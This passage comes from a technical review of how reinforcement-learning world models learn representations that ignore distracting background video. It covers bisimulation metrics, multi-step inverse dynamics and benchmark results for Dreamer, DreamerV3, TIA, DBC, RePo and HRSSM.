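### When a bisimulation metric filters noise

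For the stricter version, Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric assigns a distance of zero to any two images with the same task state. The proof extends the reasoning about states A and B to random changes. The rewards match, and however erratically the background moves, *W* can pair next images that share a task state, which adds no distance.

The exact metric requires a maximum over all actions, which is hard to compute when actions are continuous, like the forces on the cheetah's joints. Practical methods usually replace this maximum with the current policy's expected reward and its distribution over next states. Luo and colleagues show that this policy-dependent metric also filters out noise, provided the policy ignores the noise.

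Even an optimal policy can fail that condition. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 now, another gives a reward of 1 on the next step, and neither gives any other reward. At a discount of 0.9, both have a return of 0.9, so a policy that picks the first action when the background is bright and the second when it is dark is optimal. But the immediate rewards differ, so the metric assigns a nonzero distance to two images of the same task state because of their backgrounds. An encoder trained to match that distance would keep the brightness of the background, and the policy could keep responding to it.

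Approximating the metric adds further problems. The policy-dependent metric describes the current policy, but the sampled rewards come from stored experience that older policies collected. Errors in the learned transition models also carry over into the distances. And the metric loss is usually one of several losses that train the encoder, so the others may pull the latent state away from what the metric loss favors.

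Some methods also avoid computing *W* by drawing one next state for each image and comparing the two states. In the earlier example, X leads to A or B with equal probability. Two independent draws from X differ half the time, so this shortcut gives X a distance of 0.5*c* from itself. Luo and colleagues note that the best-known version, the MICo distance, has this flaw unless both the policy and the environment are deterministic. The shortcut may still help in practice, but the proof for the exact metric doesn't cover it.

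### Finding the controllable state from actions

Inverse dynamics can filter out exogenous noise without reward, since the noise doesn't help predict the agent's action. But the simplest version, which uses only the images immediately before and after the action, may also discard parts of the endogenous state.

For example, an agent in a corridor with nine positions can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into the wall at either end. An encoder could label the positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Any two successive labels are enough to identify the action, but the agent can't tell the first, fourth and seventh positions apart.

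In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) found a similar mistake with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions. An encoder trained on single steps merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions.

Their remedy is to predict the first action from two images *k* steps apart, for many values of *k*. From the fourth position in the corridor, the agent can reach position seven in three steps only if it starts by going right, and position one only if it starts by going left. The encoder now has to give positions one and seven different labels.

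The background drops out of this prediction. For two images *x* and *x′* with endogenous states *s* and *s′*, the best possible predictor is

$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, k)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, b, k)}$$

where π is the policy that collected the data. The full expression also includes the probability that the background changed as it did over those *k* steps. That probability is the same for every action, so it cancels.

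Predicting actions doesn't require the background, but an encoder could still store it. Lamb and colleagues therefore choose, among the encoders that predict actions best, the one with the fewest distinct outputs. They prove that grouping observations more coarsely than the true endogenous states makes predictions worse, so this encoder recovers exactly those states. In practice, they approximate it by limiting how much information the latent state can hold.

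The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The endogenous states are finite in number and change deterministically.
- The agent can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps.
- The policy that collects the data tries every action in every state and ignores the background.

The result also assumes unlimited data. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a finite set of states rules out continuous control, which includes Cheetah Run, and makes the method infeasible for an arm with many joints. Like the policy-dependent metric, the method loses its guarantee if the agent's behaviour responds to the video. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem, but the agent may then never reach states that require a long, precise sequence of actions.

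Efroni and colleagues give a guarantee for limited data. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, commits to a sequence of actions in advance, follows it and records the final image. A classifier then learns to guess from the image which sequence the agent followed. If two sequences are equally likely whatever the image shows, they lead to the same endogenous state, and the algorithm drops one of them. It extends the remaining sequences by one action and repeats the process. With high probability, the number of episodes it needs is at most on the order of

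$$S^2 A^2 H \ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|\,S A H}{\delta}$$

for *S* endogenous states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode, a set 𝓕 of possible classifiers and a failure probability δ. The number of exogenous states doesn't appear. A complicated background may still raise the cost a little, because recognising the agent in front of it could require a larger 𝓕, but that enters only through a logarithm.

This guarantee has strict conditions too. The endogenous dynamics may differ from deterministic ones by at most 1/(4*SH*), which is 1 in 800 for 10 states and 20 steps, and 𝓕 must contain the ideal classifier. When both conditions hold, the agent learns how to reach every endogenous state. It can then learn a near-optimal policy for any reward function, so it doesn't use reward until after the representation has formed.

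### Learning from video without actions

Online video is plentiful but rarely includes a record of the actions behind it. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) studied what an encoder can learn from images alone. One method they analysed is forward modelling, which predicts a later frame from the current one.

When the noise is independent from frame to frame, like random static, forward modelling can provably recover the true states. Static in the current frame doesn't help predict the next frame, so storing it in the representation would not improve the prediction. The proof requires that the videos cover all the states the agent might need, that whoever made them did not react to the noise, and that different states lead to detectably different futures. The result fits Fu and colleagues' finding that white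 noise did Dreamer much less harm than driving videos.

The result is very different when exogenous noise persists over time. Misra and colleagues give the example of a screen showing a grid of identical mazes, each with its own moving figure. The agent controls only one of the figures, and the video doesn't show which one unless the actions are recorded too. The encoder therefore has to represent the positions of all the figures. With nine mazes of 20 positions each, it must distinguish 20⁹, or 512 billion, combinations instead of 20 positions.

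Their theorem makes this precise. An encoder trained on video and then frozen can leave the agent more than ε short of the best return if it has no more than

$$2^{1/(4\varepsilon) - 1}$$

distinct outputs. For ε = 0.01, that is about 17 million. More video doesn't help, and neither does more practice on the task, even though an agent could learn the same environments efficiently by interacting with them directly. The agent does receive rewards while it practises, but by then the encoder can no longer change.

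Actions are enough to solve the maze problem. Lamb and colleagues built a version with nine mazes and recorded one figure's actions. From 3,000 samples, their method recovered that figure's position almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. The theorem therefore supports the selection claim, that something has to favour task-relevant content, but does not show that it has to be reward.

The theorem also describes the worst case. Forward modelling may still work if the agent's state predicts future frames better than any other equally small piece of information. A first-person game, where the player's movement changes the whole view, is a much more favourable case than a small cheetah in front of a driving video.

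### Four kinds of information

Actions and reward identify different things, as an example in *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows. Someone opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible, and the movement scares away a bird. The weather affects how much light comes in, and a plane crosses the sky in the distance.

In the table, "yes" means training an encoder on the signal favors keeping the item. "Depends" means the answer depends on how regularly the item changes.

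| | Affects reward | Does not affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | Curtain. Action: yes. Reward: yes. Predictability: depends. | Bird. Action: yes. Reward: no. Predictability: depends. |
| **Uncontrollable** | Weather. Action: no. Reward: yes. Predictability: depends. | Plane. Action: no. Reward: no. Predictability: depends. |

Inverse dynamics covers the top row, and bisimulation covers the left column. Only the two together single out the curtain, which Wang and colleagues' method aims to keep. Temporal predictability doesn't correspond to any row or column. It helps exclude random static, but a plane on a steady course may be the easiest of the four things to predict.

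Wang and colleagues count something as uncontrollable only if it neither responds to the controllable part of the world nor influences it. The wind doesn't meet this definition for a sailor. The sailor can't change it, but it moves the boat, so a model of the boat has to include it.

Even then, the agent can't always ignore the uncontrollable part. Wang and colleagues show that ignoring it is safe when it only adds an amount to the reward, because that amount is the same whatever the agent does. Bisimulation would still keep this part because it changes the reward, so bisimulation can preserve more than the agent needs to act well. The weather in their example doesn't strictly meet the condition, because bright sun makes an open curtain worth more, but opening the curtain is still the best choice on any day. If an open curtain also let out heat, the best choice could depend on the weather.

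Traffic lights are a clearer exception. A driver can't influence them, and they don't move the car, but their colour determines whether driving on is rewarded or penalised. An encoder trained only to predict actions need not keep the colour, unless the driver's actions already depend on it. The same problem arises with the target in Reacher, which the arm has to reach but never moves.

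## Benchmark experiments: reconstruction-based agents with distracting backgrounds

If a reconstruction loss divides a model's capacity according to how much pixels vary, an agent like Dreamer should earn much less reward when a video plays behind its task, and a larger model should lose less reward. Many experiments bear on the first prediction, but very few bear on the second. The scores also depend on how researchers built each test, especially on whether the agent had seen the test backgrounds during training.

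### Natural images and driving videos

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the usual test environments were too simple to be a good test of real-world performance. The source code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes, and the core of MuJoCo, the physics engine behind many control tasks, takes up about 1 megabyte. Natural images and videos were an easy way to add complexity that no short program could generate.

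Their first tasks used photographs as the task itself rather than as distractors. In one, the agent uncovers a hidden image piece by piece by moving a small window, and guesses at each step what the image shows. In another, it moves across a street scene until it reaches a given kind of object. The agents trained on one set of images and were tested on another, so the scores measure generalisation.

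Later work on world models took up the video tasks. Zhang, Wu and Pineau replaced the black pixels in Atari games with clips of people driving cars from Kinetics, a large collection of videos of human activities. They played the frames in order, so the background moved smoothly. Training and test episodes drew on the same 840 clips, so these tasks measure learning under distraction but provide little evidence of how an agent copes with new backgrounds.

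They tested four model-free agents on 16 games. With video in the background, the agents failed completely at some games and scored only slightly lower in others. They also tried random noise in four games, and scores were generally between those with a black background and those with video. In Amidar, two agents did almost as well with noise as with a black background but far worse with video. None of these agents had a reconstruction loss, so video must also make a task harder in ways that don't involve reconstruction.

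On simulated robot tasks, the same videos did surprisingly little harm to the agents' performance. Zhang, Wu and Pineau suspected that the agents were ignoring the camera, so they replaced the entire observation with random noise. Two agents still learned policies as good as before. These agents had learned a sequence of movements that earned reward whatever the camera showed, which is called open-loop control. The researchers therefore left the robot tasks out of their proposed benchmark. A high score with a video background doesn't by itself prove that an agent can pick out its own body.

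Zhang, McAllister and colleagues later put grayscale driving clips behind tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Fu and colleagues used this version to test Dreamer.

### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of irrelevant visual variation to six control tasks without changing their physics. The background shows clips from DAVIS, a collection of short videos, played forwards and then backwards to avoid sudden cuts. The colours of all the objects and the position of the camera also change. Each kind of variation can occur either only between episodes (the static setting) or continuously during them (the dynamic setting).

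At the easy level, the camera's angles can vary by up to 9 degrees, and its distance from the scene can shrink by 5 percent or grow by 15 percent. Each colour channel can shift by a tenth of its range, and the background comes from a pool of 4 videos. The medium level doubles these numbers. Stone and colleagues also ran a "blind" version with the camera turned backwards, to measure how much reward an agent can get from an open-loop policy, without seeing anything relevant. In the dynamic setting at medium difficulty, the best agents barely beat the blind version.

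Changing the background, colours and camera together did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. One of the strongest agents was a version of QT-Opt, a model-free method from robotics, trained on randomly cropped images. At medium difficulty in the dynamic setting, it kept 83 percent of its undistracted score with only the background changing, 91 percent with only the colours changing and 52 percent with only the camera moving. Multiplying these gives 39 percent, but it kept only 13 percent with all three together. Much of the difficulty comes from the camera, so a score from the full suite can't be compared with one from a test that changes only the background.

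Stone and colleagues tested learning and generalisation separately. Among agents trained without distractions, the best lost half their score when tested with a faint video that made up less than a tenth of the blended background. Other agents trained with videos and were then tested on those videos and on 30 new ones. Adding more training videos made the task harder to learn, so scores on those videos fell. It also prepared the agents better for unfamiliar scenes, as scores on the new videos rose before levelling off.

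All the agents in this study were model-free, so its results can't show what a reconstruction loss does. World-model researchers have often used only part of the suite. Islam and Huber, for example, used its DAVIS backgrounds but kept the camera and colours fixed.

### Failing to learn and failing to generalise

A low score on new videos could mean that the agent never learned the task with a video background, or that it learned the task but could not handle an unfamiliar background. Fu and colleagues separated these possibilities for the original Dreamer by training it with a plain background, driving videos or white noise, and then testing it with videos of people walking dogs in the background.

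The agent trained with a plain background failed to generalise. Its score dropped from 876 to 21 in Cheetah Run and from 728 to 127 in Walker Run. Training with white noise helped only a little, as the Cheetah Run score still fell to 227.

The agent trained with driving videos did about as well when tested with dog-walking videos. It averaged 313 in Cheetah Run, 186 in Hopper Stand and 531 in Walker Run, all within 13 points of its scores with driving videos. Its scores in Cheetah and Hopper were low even with the kind of video it had trained on, so the problem arose during training. This suggests that most of the drop in score reported in later studies that test only on new videos is also a failure to learn.

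### Dreamer at half, normal and double size

The best-known evidence on model size comes from the same paper. Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer on Cheetah Run with half, one and two times its normal number of world-model parameters, using either a plain background or driving videos for each size. They changed the size by making layers narrower or wider, and kept depth, learning rates and other settings the same. They compared scores after 1 million steps.

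Model size affected the score only marginally when the background was plain. All three models did much worse with video backgrounds, but the score rose with each increase in size.

Fu and colleagues inferred that the background was using up the model's capacity. The cheetah's body, the physics and the reward are the same in both versions, so the amount of task-relevant information is too. The half-size model did well with a plain background, so it had room for that information. If it did badly with video and a larger model did better, the extra capacity must have been needed for the video, since nothing else had been added. Dreamer's reconstructions fit this explanation, because they showed the background but missed the outline of the agent's body.

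The argument assumes that the same information is equally easy to extract from both kinds of image. But a cheetah is harder to find in front of moving traffic than against a plain background, and a wider encoder might be better at finding it whatever the training loss. Results from Hutson and colleagues suggest that this difficulty matters in Cheetah Run. With grayscale driving videos in the background, DreamerV3's score fell from 521 to 244 and DrQ-v2's from 736 to 364. Both scores fell by about half, and reconstruction can't explain the drop for DrQ-v2, a model-free agent with no reconstruction loss.

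In Hopper Stand, DreamerV3's score fell from 867 with a plain background to 174 with video, while DrQ-v2's went from 753 to 781. The video did not make the task noticeably harder for DrQ-v2, whose encoder learned directly from the task. Each agent had only three runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But Hopper gives clearer evidence than Cheetah that something specific to the world model went wrong. Fu and colleagues ran their size experiment on Cheetah.

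There are other possible explanations for the effect of size. Wider networks may learn faster from the same number of updates. With a plain background, Dreamer was already scoring close to 900 out of 1,000, which left little room for a larger model to do better. A small advantage could also compound, because a slightly better model trains a slightly better policy, which collects more examples of running, and those examples improve the model further.

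Another result favours the wasted-capacity explanation. Fu and colleagues' own method, which uses a second model to absorb content unrelated to reward, beat Dreamer at all three sizes. It split the same total number of parameters between its two models, so the one the policy used was half the size of Dreamer's. If the problem had been that the networks were too small to pick out the cheetah against a background of traffic, halving the policy's model should have made performance worse. Wasted capacity is therefore probably a large part of the problem, though the size experiment covers only one task and a fourfold range of sizes.

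### DreamerV3 with and without distraction

Later versions of Dreamer are much stronger on ordinary tasks, but they still do badly when a video plays in the background. *MuDreamer* reports DreamerV3's scores on 20 control tasks after 1 million steps, with three random seeds per task. The mean score was 739.6 with plain backgrounds and 83.6 with driving videos. A random policy averaged 47.9, so DreamerV3 kept only about 5 percent of its advantage over random behaviour when the videos were added. It did worse than random on four of the tasks with videos, including Cartpole Balance and Cup Catch.

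This comparison has two weaknesses. Hafner and colleagues reported the scores for plain backgrounds, but the scores for video come from the MuDreamer team's reimplementation, so differences in the code could explain some of the gap. The test videos also differed from the training videos, although both sets showed people driving. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the new videos probably caused little of the loss, but they tested an older agent.

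Islam and Huber ran DreamerV3 themselves with and without distracting backgrounds, using the official code, five seeds and 500,000 steps. Its mean score on six tasks fell from 777.3 without distractions to 397.0 with them. They drew a new background frame at random at every step, so the backgrounds had no continuous motion.

The table compares DreamerV3's scores on the six tasks that the two studies share. The first pair of columns comes from *MuDreamer* and the second from Islam and Huber.

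| Task | Plain, 1M steps | Continuous video, 1M steps | Plain, 500k steps | Random frames, 500k steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 819.1 | 145.7 | 849.2 | 124.6 |
| Cheetah Run | 728.7 | 94.3 | 885.0 | 267.3 |
| Hopper Hop | 369.6 | 0.6 | 265.8 | 0.7 |
| Walker Stand | 976.7 | 254.4 | 976.8 | 965.6 |
| Walker Walk | 955.8 | 164.7 | 963.0 | 737.8 |
| Walker Run | 757.8 | 78.7 | 723.9 | 286.2 |
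| Mean | 768.0 | 123.1 | 777.3 | 397.0 |

In the table, DreamerV3 lost 84 percent of its mean score with continuous video and 49 percent with random frames, despite training for half as long with random frames. This suggests that continuous video is harder for DreamerV3, as the theory predicts, whereas Islam and Huber describe random frames as the much harder setting. However, the studies used different videos and implementations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous motion.

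The harm also varies greatly from task to task. With random frames, the agent lost almost nothing in Walker Stand and nearly everything in Hopper Hop. Fu and colleagues found that the original Dreamer lost little in Walker Stand and Walker Walk but a great deal in Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch, which they attributed partly to the small objects in those tasks. The mean loss therefore depends heavily on which tasks a study includes, and would be much smaller on a benchmark made up mostly of Walker tasks than on one based on Cup Catch.

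Even scores for plain backgrounds vary between studies. DreamerV3's scores in Cheetah Run range from 521 in Hutson and colleagues' experiments to 885 in Islam and Huber's. With driving videos as backgrounds, *MuDreamer* reports 94 for this task. Hutson and colleagues report 244, but they used only 2,000 grayscale frames, which may have made the background easier to deal with. Scores from the same study are a much better guide to the effect of distraction than scores from different studies.

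DreamerV3 gets some protection against noise from its KL term and the stochastic part of its latent state. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late, because the reconstruction loss has already pushed the encoder to compress the whole image into one vector that mixes the background with the agent's body. The dynamics network then has to predict this mixture. Its imagined rollouts therefore include backgrounds as well as movements, and the policy has to learn from both.

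Their experiments also bear on whether DreamerV3 simply needs more training. They trained each agent for 3 million steps with continuous video, three times as many as in *MuDreamer*, and ran three seeds per task. DreamerV3 still scored well below their method, which filters what enters the latent state and matches DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds. Longer training may narrow the gap, but 3 million steps did not close it.

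### Whether larger models remove the gap

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the size comparison with a recent agent and a distracting video. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025) comes closest, comparing two sizes of DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks. The larger model did better in Walker Run and worse in Quadruped Walk. Larger models have helped DreamerV3 more in harder environments, according to the paper. The mixed result is a reason not to expect performance to improve steadily with size even without a distractor, but it doesn't show whether extra capacity would help the agent cope with one.

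The models in the distraction experiments are small. Fu and colleagues report a total of 10 million parameters for the world models in their main control experiments, so even their double-size Dreamer had at most about 20 million. The DreamerV3 in *MuDreamer* had 17.9 million and still lost nearly all its advantage over random behaviour. This shows that a newer design of about this size is not enough to solve the problem, but the two studies can't show the effect of size because they used different agents and videos.

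A proper test would require training one agent at several sizes, up to at least ten times larger than these, with and without video. Researchers would have to report scores at several points in training, to separate the effect of capacity from that of faster learning. They would also have to specify which parts of the model grew. The DreamerV3 in Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues' experiments has the same limit of 160 bits per new image as DreamerV2. Widening the other layers would help the network use those bits better but would not raise the limit.

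If the gap closed at some larger model size, the selection claim would hold only for models below that size. Selection could still be worthwhile, because a small model that ignores the traffic would take less compute to train and run than a large one that represents it. If the gap stayed open as the models grew, limited capacity would be a poor explanation for it, and competition between the losses during training would be the leading candidate.

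### Reward prediction in the failing agents

Dreamer and DreamerV3 train on reward prediction, so the agents in these experiments failed even though they were trained with a reward gradient. Fu and colleagues point out that adding reward prediction to reconstruction was not enough to produce a latent state limited to task-relevant features. This weakens the case for citing these results, as people sometimes do, as evidence that a world model needs reward.

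The reward loss may have been too weak relative to the pixel errors, or the current reward may provide too little information about what the policy needs. The benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right, because researchers varied the background but not the reward loss.

The scores are strong evidence that reconstructing everything reduces the performance of models of this size, particularly when the background is a continuous video and the agent is small. They do not show that the remedy has to involve reward. Any method that kept the video out of the latent state might recover the lost reward, whether it relied on rewards, actions or a mask supplied by a person.

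The agent that *MuDreamer* introduces, which trains its world model without the reconstruction gradient, averaged 517.0 on the same 20 tasks with the same kind of video, against 83.6 for DreamerV3. Its decoder still reconstructs images, but the reconstruction errors no longer affect the latent state. The model instead learns from predicting rewards, values and the agent's own actions, so the improvement could come from any of these signals or from removing the reconstruction gradient. Testing whether reward determines what the model represents requires keeping the background the same and changing only how reward reaches the model.

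## Intervention experiments: letting reward shape the model

Dreamer and DreamerV3 already train on reward prediction, but they still do badly when a video plays in the background. Several research groups have therefore given reward more influence over the latent state. Some use it to set the distances between latent states or to divide the image's content between two models. Others drop image reconstruction and train on rewards or values instead. Most of these methods score far higher than Dreamer under distraction. But they change several parts of the agent at once, so a high score doesn't show whether reward shaped the representation, selected from what was learned through another loss, or contributed little.

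### Matching distances to differences in reward

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) is the method that Zhang, McAllister and colleagues built on the bisimulation metric. It has no decoder. Each training step takes a batch of stored experience, shuffles a copy of it and pairs the two, so that every observation gets a random partner. For a pair with latent states *zᵢ* and *zⱼ*, the loss is

$$J = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 \;-\; |r_i - r_j| \;-\; \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_i, a_i),\ \hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

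The first term is the current distance between the two latent states, summed over their 50 coordinates. The second is the difference between the rewards the agent received. The third is the discounted distance between the next latent states that a learned dynamics model *P̂* predicts. The loss is zero when the first term equals the sum of the other two.

The bars over *z* mark stop-gradients, which treat those latent states as constants when gradients are calculated, so this loss changes the encoder only through the first term. Without the stop-gradients, training could also lower the loss by moving the target towards the distance the encoder already produces.

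The dynamics model outputs a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, because the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has a closed form:

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \Sigma_i^{1/2} - \Sigma_j^{1/2} \rVert_F^2$$

If the coordinates are independent, this is the sum of the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations, so computing it doesn't require a search for the optimal way to turn one distribution into the other.

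Suppose two frames show the cheetah in the same pose in front of different traffic. Both have a reward of 0.6, and the dynamics model predicts the same next latent state for each. The target distance is 0, so if the encoder places the frames 2 apart, the loss is 4 and its gradient moves them closer together. Two other frames have rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, and their predicted next states have means 1 apart and equal spreads. With γ at 0.99, their target distance is 0.5 + 0.99, or 1.49. Early in training, the traffic would make the predictions for the first pair differ, but γ shrinks that part of the target each time the calculation repeats.

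The encoder also learns from self-prediction, through errors in predicting the next latent state, and from the critic's value gradient. DBC is a model-free agent that learns its policy from real experience and uses its dynamics model only to train the encoder. Reward shapes much of the representation, since a bisimulation metric merges all observations when every reward is equal. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) raises a related concern that SimSR, a later bisimulation method, may struggle with sparse rewards because its objective depends entirely on reward.

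Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on nine control tasks with ten random seeds each. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, an agent that learns by reconstruction, generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than SLAC and better than versions of itself that replaced the metric loss with a reconstruction loss or a contrastive loss. A contrastive loss trains an encoder to tell matching observations from mismatched ones.

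They also tested DBC on a highway in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. The agent had 1,000 steps to drive as far as possible among 20 other vehicles, using five roof cameras that together covered 300 degrees. The reward was metres of progress minus penalties for collisions and steering. Over three seeds, DBC's final performance was 46.8 percent higher than the next best method's. It drove 179 metres on average, against 123 for the same model-free algorithm without a separate representation loss. DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next latent states but doesn't match distances to a metric, drove 107 metres, though its crashes were less severe than DBC's. Both of these methods learn from reward too, so DBC's lead has to come from how it uses reward.

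How reward is used matters a great deal. In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) point out that DBC estimates the distance between two observations from one independently drawn action for each. Two copies of the same observation can therefore have different actions and rewards, which gives the observation a positive distance from itself. Their correction uses the same random numbers to draw both actions. They tested it on six tasks with background videos and a moving camera, using five seeds per task. DrQ, a model-free agent that trains on randomly shifted images, averaged a score of 289 across the tasks. Adding DBC's loss lowered the average to 196, while adding the corrected loss raised it to 447.

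### Sorting the image into two models

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps reconstruction but divides the work between two Dreamer-style world models. A task model has the latent state *s⁺* and a distractor model has *s⁻*. Each decodes its own image, and a learned mask *M*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, blends the two:

$$\hat{o} = M \odot \hat{o}^{+} + (1 - M) \odot \hat{o}^{-}$$

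The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The two models minimise different losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(s^+) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^+$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distractor}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(s^-) - \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(s^-) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^-$$

The losses for the task model and the distractor model both include the error of the blended image. The task model is also trained to predict reward, as in Dreamer. The distractor model's loss includes the reward term with its sign reversed. Before each update of the distractor model, a small network takes several training steps to predict reward from *s⁻*. The update then changes the distractor model to make those predictions worse, which removes information about reward.

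A distractor model that encoded nothing would satisfy the reversed reward loss perfectly. The task model would then have to reconstruct the whole image, including the traffic, and the agent would be equivalent to an ordinary Dreamer. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues added a decoder that reconstructs the full image from the distractor model's state *s⁻* alone, with its loss given by the λ_O term. Policy learning uses only *s⁺*.

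TIA trains both models through reconstruction and uses reward to divide information between them. The reversed loss removes from the distractor model only information that helps predict the current reward, so in principle a limb that matters only for later strides could end up in either model. In practice, the task model's reconstructions showed the agent's body, and the network that predicted reward from the distractor model's state, *s⁻*, did no better than always guessing the average reward.

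Fu and colleagues first tested TIA in ManyWorld, a small environment they built in which the agent moves a blue block to a goal while similar blocks act as distractors. Averaged over five seeds, Dreamer scored 243 with one distractor and 217 with two, while TIA scored 246 in both cases. The differences between the two methods were much larger on control tasks with driving videos, also tested with five seeds.

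| Task | Dreamer | TIA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 | 596 | 0.014 |
| Walker Run | 520 | 625 | 0.052 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 | 557 | 0.061 |

Scores varied so much between runs that only the Hopper result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Fu and colleagues attributed much of this variation to the constant supply of unfamiliar videos. When they repeated Cheetah Run with only 16 videos, the variation shrank and TIA was significantly better. TIA helped little on Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch, which remained very hard for both agents.

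Researchers who add distractors themselves might accidentally suit them to their method, so the team also tested TIA on six unmodified Atari games in which model-based agents had done poorly. TIA clearly beat DreamerV2 in Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. In those three games, 100 million steps of training were enough for TIA to match or beat two model-free agents trained for 200 million. But TIA was also larger than DreamerV2 in the Atari tests, unlike on the control tasks. Its task model was as large as DreamerV2's whole world model, about 20 million parameters, and its distractor model added another 12 million.

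TIA is sensitive to its two new weights. On the control tasks, λ_O ranged from 0.25 for Walker to 2.5 for Finger Spin, and λ_R was 20,000 or 30,000, though a single pair of values worked for all six Atari games. If the distractor model dominates the reconstruction, the task model does not represent the agent's body and the policy does about as well as a random one. If the task model dominates, TIA behaves like a smaller Dreamer.

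The first kind of failure can also sustain itself. A policy that no longer receives information about the body earns near-random rewards, so the reversed loss has little information to remove. Fu and colleagues note that rewards are sparse and noisy at the start of training for the same reason. They expect performance might drop when rewards are very sparse, but they didn't test this.

### Predicting reward under an information limit

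Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, removed the image target altogether. They wanted latent states *z* that contain as much information as possible about rewards, while limiting the information they take from the images:

$$\max\ I(z_{1:T};\, r_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(z_{1:T};\, o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) < \epsilon$$

Neither quantity can be computed directly, so RePo uses a bound for each. The accuracy of a reward predictor gives a lower bound on the information about reward, up to a constant. Dreamer's KL term, the gap between the latent state inferred with the new image and the one predicted without it, gives an upper bound on the information from images. Written as a loss, this becomes

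$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\ln q(r_t \mid z_t)\Big] + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\Big] - \epsilon\Big)$$

Training raises β when the KL term exceeds ε and lowers β when the term is below ε. The result is the Dreamer objective without its reconstruction loss and with an automatically adjusted weight on the KL term.

Encoding a television picture that changes unpredictably adds to the KL term at every step and doesn't improve reward predictions, so training pushes the picture out of the latent state. The pose of a limb can stay even if it affects only later rewards, because it helps the dynamics network predict the later states that affect reward, which lowers the KL term at those steps. As in Dreamer, though, the KL term should only weakly discourage encoding a very predictable video.

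The KL term includes a form of self-prediction, but on its own it is smallest when every image gets the same latent state. Only the reward loss counters this collapse, so RePo depends on reward both to form the representation and to select its content. The original Dreamer did poorly when Hafner and colleagues trained it this way. In RePo's ablations, results depended heavily on ε and on the balance between the two directions of the KL term, which may partly explain Dreamer's poor performance.

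On six control tasks with video backgrounds, RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, TIA, DBC and three other methods. Zhu and colleagues also tested RePo and Dreamer on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random online videos. After 15,000 steps, the robot reached the goal in 62.5 percent of attempts with RePo and in none with Dreamer.

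### Adding masked prediction

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes HRSSM, which combines a reward-based distance with a training objective that doesn't need reward. Its main network receives video with blocks missing, each covering a patch of the image over several frames. A second network of the same design, whose weights slowly follow the main network's, receives the complete video. The main network learns to reproduce the second network's latent states from the incomplete video. A bisimulation loss and a reward predictor train the main network at the same time.

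To fill in the missing blocks, the main network has to learn how things in the scene fit together and move. It can learn this from traffic as easily as from a leg, so masked prediction builds the representation without favouring the agent's body. The bisimulation and reward losses, by contrast, could make it favour the body.

In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran HRSSM on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with all three kinds of distraction. After 500,000 steps, HRSSM averaged 599 over five seeds, compared with 277 for DreamerV3. They also list HRSSM's published results on Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm works in front of scans of real rooms. For lifting a cube, HRSSM scored 284, TIA 274 and RePo 83. For turning a tap, HRSSM scored 278, TIA 47 and RePo 92.

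Zhu and colleagues had reported that RePo's performance reached its ceiling on both of these tasks. The two sets of results may differ because of training length or implementation, but the disagreement is a reason not to rank these methods by a single comparison.

### Predicting value instead of the image

Another approach is to train the whole model on the quantities that planning uses. The best-known example is MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. It encodes an observation into a latent state, then applies its dynamics network *K* times using the actions the agent took. At each step, the model is trained to match the observed reward, an estimate of value and the move probabilities produced by a tree search. No loss compares the latent states with later images, so only reward, value and the search results shape what the model represents. This aim is close to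 value equivalence.

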